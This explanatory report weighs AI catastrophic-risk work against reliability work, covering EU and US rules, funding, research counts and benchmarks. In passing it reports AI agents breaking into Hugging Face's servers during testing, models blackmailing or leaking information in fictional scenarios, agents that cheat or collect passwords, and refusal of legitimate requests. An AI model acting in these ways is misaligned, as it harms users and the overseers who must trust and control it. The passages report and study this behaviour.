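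The duties for the most capable general-purpose models address "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm to public health or safety. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must test it, including with deliberate attacks. The developer must also protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and try to reduce serious risks.

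In 2026 the EU amended the Act, and the two sets of duties now run on different timetables. The Council of the EU gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products start in August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The EU's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a date the amendment did not change (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

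So the duties that best match established engineering practice will come into force after the ones aimed partly at disasters that have not yet happened. To enforce a rule on accuracy, someone first has to decide how accurate a benefits system must be, and for which groups of people, and then do the same for every other use. European standards bodies had not finished that work, which was one of the main reasons for the delay. The systemic-risk duties are mostly process rules, so they could start without an agreed numerical threshold.

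The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the delay solves nothing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, companies will face the same problem at the end of 2027.

The systemic-risk rules also have a weakness, because the amount of computing power used in training is a crude guide to danger. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, arguing that a mistake only causes some unnecessary paperwork. That is true when a harmless model falls above the threshold, but missing a dangerous model below it is a worse mistake, and becomes more likely as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. The Act lets the Commission designate such a model individually, but officials would first have to find out that it was dangerous.

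#### The American framework

The United States has taken a less formal approach. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says this is not a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that companies now need permission in practice.

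| Rule | What triggers it | What the company does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Use in a listed area, such as public benefits | Meets standards of accuracy, robustness and human oversight | Most start in December 2027, the rest in August 2028 |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | A very large or capable general-purpose model | Tests the model, reduces serious risks, reports incidents | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
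| US access before release | The planned release of a leading model | Lets the government examine it for up to 30 days | Voluntary on paper |

The American framework gives officials evidence that only companies had before, and it can do so quickly. But unlike the registration rule that Casper and colleagues propose, it doesn't cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

The framework also falls short of Merton's norms. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the government would not explain how the framework works. If officials delay a model, outsiders can't tell whether they found a real danger, made a mistake or wanted to help a competitor. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped a tester design a weapon would help others design one. Navaie suggests several levels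 of disclosure for such cases, depending on how dangerous or commercially sensitive the information is. The government could publish which tests it ran, who ran them and whether the model passed, and show the dangerous answers only to a few independent experts.

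## Do the two kinds of work compete for money, people and attention?

A funder has to rank reliability against catastrophic risk only if both would draw on the same money, people or time. A hospital that pays engineers to improve its AI assistant takes nothing from a foundation that pays for research on AI escaping human control. But the two kinds of work compete within a government institute of 50 staff, and for the time of a graduate student who can write only one thesis.

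A grant to one kind of work takes only as much money from the other as the funder would otherwise have given it. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to research on catastrophic risk. If it would otherwise have given $1 million of that to work on reliability and $9 million to malaria nets, work on reliability has lost $1 million.

### Money

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, thinks the two kinds of work compete for money. In *Beware the Squirrel* (2023), she argues that funding for AI safety and ethics is limited, in reply to people who say that society can worry about present and distant dangers at once. Technology companies give their ethics teams a fraction of what they give their product teams, she says, so independent research depends on philanthropists and governments. When those funders decide that long-term risk matters most, less money remains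 for urgent work.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grant-making platform Manifund, estimates what philanthropists gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Staff figures are full-time equivalents.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
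| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Seven smaller funds | About $32 million | About $138 million | 11 |

The table's total rises from roughly $570 million to $1.85 billion. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because one fund gives through another. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from mid-2026, listed Longview as giving $350 million this year. Coefficient's billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, while part of the OpenAI Foundation's programme deals with present concerns such as AI's effect on young people. The table also leaves out spending by AI companies and governments. About 140 people will handle the $1.85 billion, or $13 million each, so they may be shorter of time to judge projects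 than of money.

Nobody seems to have added up spending or staff on reliability. Much of the work is ordinary engineering, and a programmer who fixes a fault in hospital software isn't counted as a safety researcher. For scale, the $1.5 billion over five years that Carchidi wants for neuro-symbolic AI is $300 million a year, about a sixth of what these funders expect to give in 2026. Catastrophic risk probably receives more philanthropic money than reliability, but reliability may well receive more overall if companies' engineering budgets count.

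Most of the philanthropic money would probably not move to reliability if donors lost interest in AI catastrophe. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety and malaria prevention. Its programme for new AI safety organisations, which offers grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk from AI, so the engineers who want to halve the hospital assistant's error rate can't compete for that money. Harding's argument is stronger for governments and for foundations with a general interest in technology, where one committee might consider both projects. Showing how often this happens would require a study of what such funders cut when they took up catastrophic risk.

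The pool of money is also growing. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe projects that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to the technology news site TNW. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion for all causes, and 1% of that would more than cover Carchidi's programme. But TNW points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on AI companies' valuations. That could make it harder for outside money to act as a check on those companies, as Harding hopes it will. One fund, Astralis, avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

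### Do customers already pay for reliability?

Critch gave robustness a low score because companies can't sell products that don't work. This is a good reason for a charity not to pay for a better coding assistant, since programmers notice bad code and can switch to a competitor. The argument is weaker when a product harms people who aren't its customers.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag possible fraud. Each false accusation costs the agency $300 in staff time and the accused family $20,000. The supplier could prevent 1,000 false accusations for $2 million. This would spare families $20 million but save the agency only $300,000, so the agency has no financial reason to buy the improvement. A court could change that by making the agency compensate the families, but only if the families found out that the software was at fault.

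A person who appears in a fake sexual video did not buy the image generator. Hugging Face had no part in the test in which agents broke into its servers.

Sometimes the feature that causes harm is also what customers pay for. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits alleging that Character.ai designed its companion chatbots to be addictive and that the bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A bot that holds a teenager's attention every night is very reliable by commercial standards. Strauss and colleagues also point out that the companies with the best data on such harms have the most to lose by publishing it.

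The market also pays for some work on catastrophic risk, because no company wants its agents to attack its customers. So market funding doesn't divide the two kinds of work as neatly as Critch's scores suggest. The market neglects harm to people outside the company and its customers, which can be as small as a false fraud accusation or as large as an engineered pandemic. The case for spending public money is stronger for preventing these harms than for improving a product that customers already test for themselves.

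### What do researchers work on?

Collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a small number of people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities. When they removed the 400 best-connected of the 4,564 authors in their network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one community rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. But about half of the 4,564 had used keywords from both fields, so a large grant for one field might draw some of them away from the other, though co-authorship data can't show how many would move.

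Counts of papers show where research effort has gone, but they depend heavily on what counts as safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, and Kasirzadeh uses it to argue for a broad safety agenda. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for work on AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, then read the candidates and discarded most of them.

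The remaining papers were sorted into eight groups by the kind of risk they address. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data that cause a program to misclassify photographs. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers on extinction. On this count, ordinary robustness gets far more attention than existential risk.

That result depends largely on the word "robust" in the search. Without it, the search would probably have missed many papers on noisy data, and a larger share of the papers found would have been about control and human values. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers tied to a single application, so a study of allergies missing from patients' records would not have qualified. Their review shows that researchers published many general methods for making AI robust, but it does not show that they studied how dependable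 AI systems are in use.

Strauss and colleagues looked more directly at use, collecting 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author from one of five leading AI companies or six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as being about safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing them, mostly before release. Work on bias came mainly from universities.

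Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with risky uses and known harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. On that basis, companies produced nine papers on medicine and universities produced 53. Companies produced six papers on persuasion and similar effects on behaviour, and universities produced 16. None of these dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

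The percentages are probably too low. The search for medical papers used "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only doctors and patients. Companies also study their products without publishing the results. But even if the percentages were doubled, deployment would still be a small part of the research.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and ideas about existential risk, which treat the model as the source of danger. Their counts can't separate these causes, because a company worried about lawsuits and one worried about extinction might both publish a lot about training models and little about what happens to customers.

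One of the two reviews finds plenty of work on ordinary robustness, and the other finds deployment neglected. Both can be right, because research on reliability doesn't have to involve a deployed system. For example, researchers can test a method for handling noisy data on a standard set of photographs without trying it in a hospital.

#### Bridging problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also looked for problems that AI safety and AI ethics share. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers were their earlier 383 plus 1,397 more, mostly from 35 research organisations. One of them read every title and abstract and chose up to three kinds of risk for each paper from a list for its field. The same person then classified the papers again using both fields' lists. A paper counted as overlap if it fitted a category from the other field's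 list.

They found seven shared concerns:

- models whose workings nobody can explain
- systems built to the wrong requirements
- misleading benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- unclear sources of training data
- distribution shift
- deliberate misuse

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call these "bridging problems" and recommend them as a place to start working together. They don't expect this to remove every disagreement, and they left out goals that might be incompatible.

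Safety and ethics researchers can also study different questions under the same heading. On distribution shift, for example, safety researchers mostly ask whether performance falls when conditions change, while ethics researchers ask whether the system becomes less fair. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do. The exact amount of overlap is uncertain because only one person classified the abstracts, and the study didn't examine who paid for the research.

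### When better products count as safety research

Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that some safety work mostly makes models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later tested how often safety benchmarks measure much the same thing as general ability.

The researchers calculated one capability score for each of 26 chat models from a dozen tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

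| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as organ transplants | 33% |
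| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −67% |

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a general improvement as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model, report a higher score on TruthfulQA and count the cost as safety spending.

How strongly a property correlates with accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model estimates its own uncertainty, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a 20% correlation.

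A safety gain can still be real when scores on the benchmark correlate highly with general capability. If a more capable model leaves fewer allergies out of its summaries, patients are safer. But a high correlation suggests that a charity needn't pay for the gain, because companies will produce it anyway while improving their products. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good.

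Later studies of agents make the relationship look less simple. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best at not carrying out harmful tasks. But when judging records of other agents' actions, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. On the main score for that judging benchmark, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the models.

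Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge did better at customer-service tasks but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation is moderate and based on 21 models, so it may not hold for newer ones. An early comparison of seven models showed an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, but the trade-off disappeared when the group tested 18.

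Other results are mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely, but not reliably. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, found several that reported the opposite, with more capable models easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Greater capability should reduce accidents caused by misunderstanding a task, but it doesn't protect against an agent that understands the task and cheats. This is one reason to fund research independently of product sales.

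### Public attention

Critics often say that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in three online experiments between February and June 2024.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and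 how much they would matter.

Reading about existential risk from AI made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it also raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

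One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will probably produce a few striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It did not appear again in the third experiment.

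This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it doesn't show what years of coverage would do. The participants could also rate every danger as serious, while a parliamentary committee with 20 days of hearings has to divide those days between subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people see AI as humanlike, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions that set agendas, hire experts and hand out money.

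Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That is reasonable advice for newspaper readers, but a funder who has already spent the year's budget on one kind of work can't also fund the other. Harding's argument was about funders, so the experiments don't refute it.

There is less evidence about legislators. The European Union put rules for everyday uses and rules for systemic risk in the same law, so concern about one did not keep the other out. It later delayed most of the rules for everyday uses, but a main reason was that technical standards were unfinished. One law can't show how legislators elsewhere would have used the time they spent on existential risk.

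### Work that serves both aims

Interpretability research studies how a model reaches its answers. Epic's sepsis tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. An engineer who could see that before release would have had good reason to doubt the tool's test results. Researchers worried about catastrophe want to use similar methods to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested or is hiding its aims.

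The two fields already share some tools. One is the autoencoder, a program that learns to convert data into another form and back, which can bring out patterns in the data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics researchers use autoencoders to study bias in how models represent people and things, while safety researchers use them to find concepts inside a model that people can recognise. A better method would help both. But a patient who wants to challenge a decision needs an explanation in plain language, and a map of a model's internal patterns won't provide one, so somebody would have to fund the extra work of producing it.

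Incident reporting also serves both aims. Outside researchers mostly learn of failures from news stories and small collections of chat logs. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access to companies' records. Approved academics would see limited samples with personal details protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. They compare this with banking, where banks are legally required to report suspicious transactions and are protected from lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

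A reporting system like this could reveal both that a hospital assistant often leaves out allergies and that an agent has started collecting passwords. Most of the work, such as agreeing on definitions and building secure access, would have to be done only once. However, Strauss and colleagues designed their proposal for systems in use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. To help prevent catastrophes, the rules would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

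### Where the aims conflict

Making a model more dependable can make it more dangerous if someone misuses it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a safety test might rate GPT-5 as less safe than the far weaker GPT-2, because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon. An assistant that solves laboratory biology problems reliably enough to help people develop vaccines will also help the rare customer who wants to start a pandemic.

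The usual safeguard against misuse is to train the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, but it then refuses some legitimate ones too, which makes it less reliable for other users. Suppose it receives a million legitimate requests and ten dangerous ones, and it refuses 2% of the legitimate requests and 90% of the dangerous ones. It would then block nine dangerous requests and 20,000 legitimate ones. Someone worried about pandemics might think that well worth it, but an engineer responsible for reliability would count 20,000 failures.

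Better safeguards would help both of them. If the assistant wrongly refused only 0.1% of legitimate requests, the number of wrongful refusals would fall to 1,000. But the company would still have to choose how cautious to make the assistant, and that caution would leave some legitimate users, such as a vaccine team, waiting for an answer.
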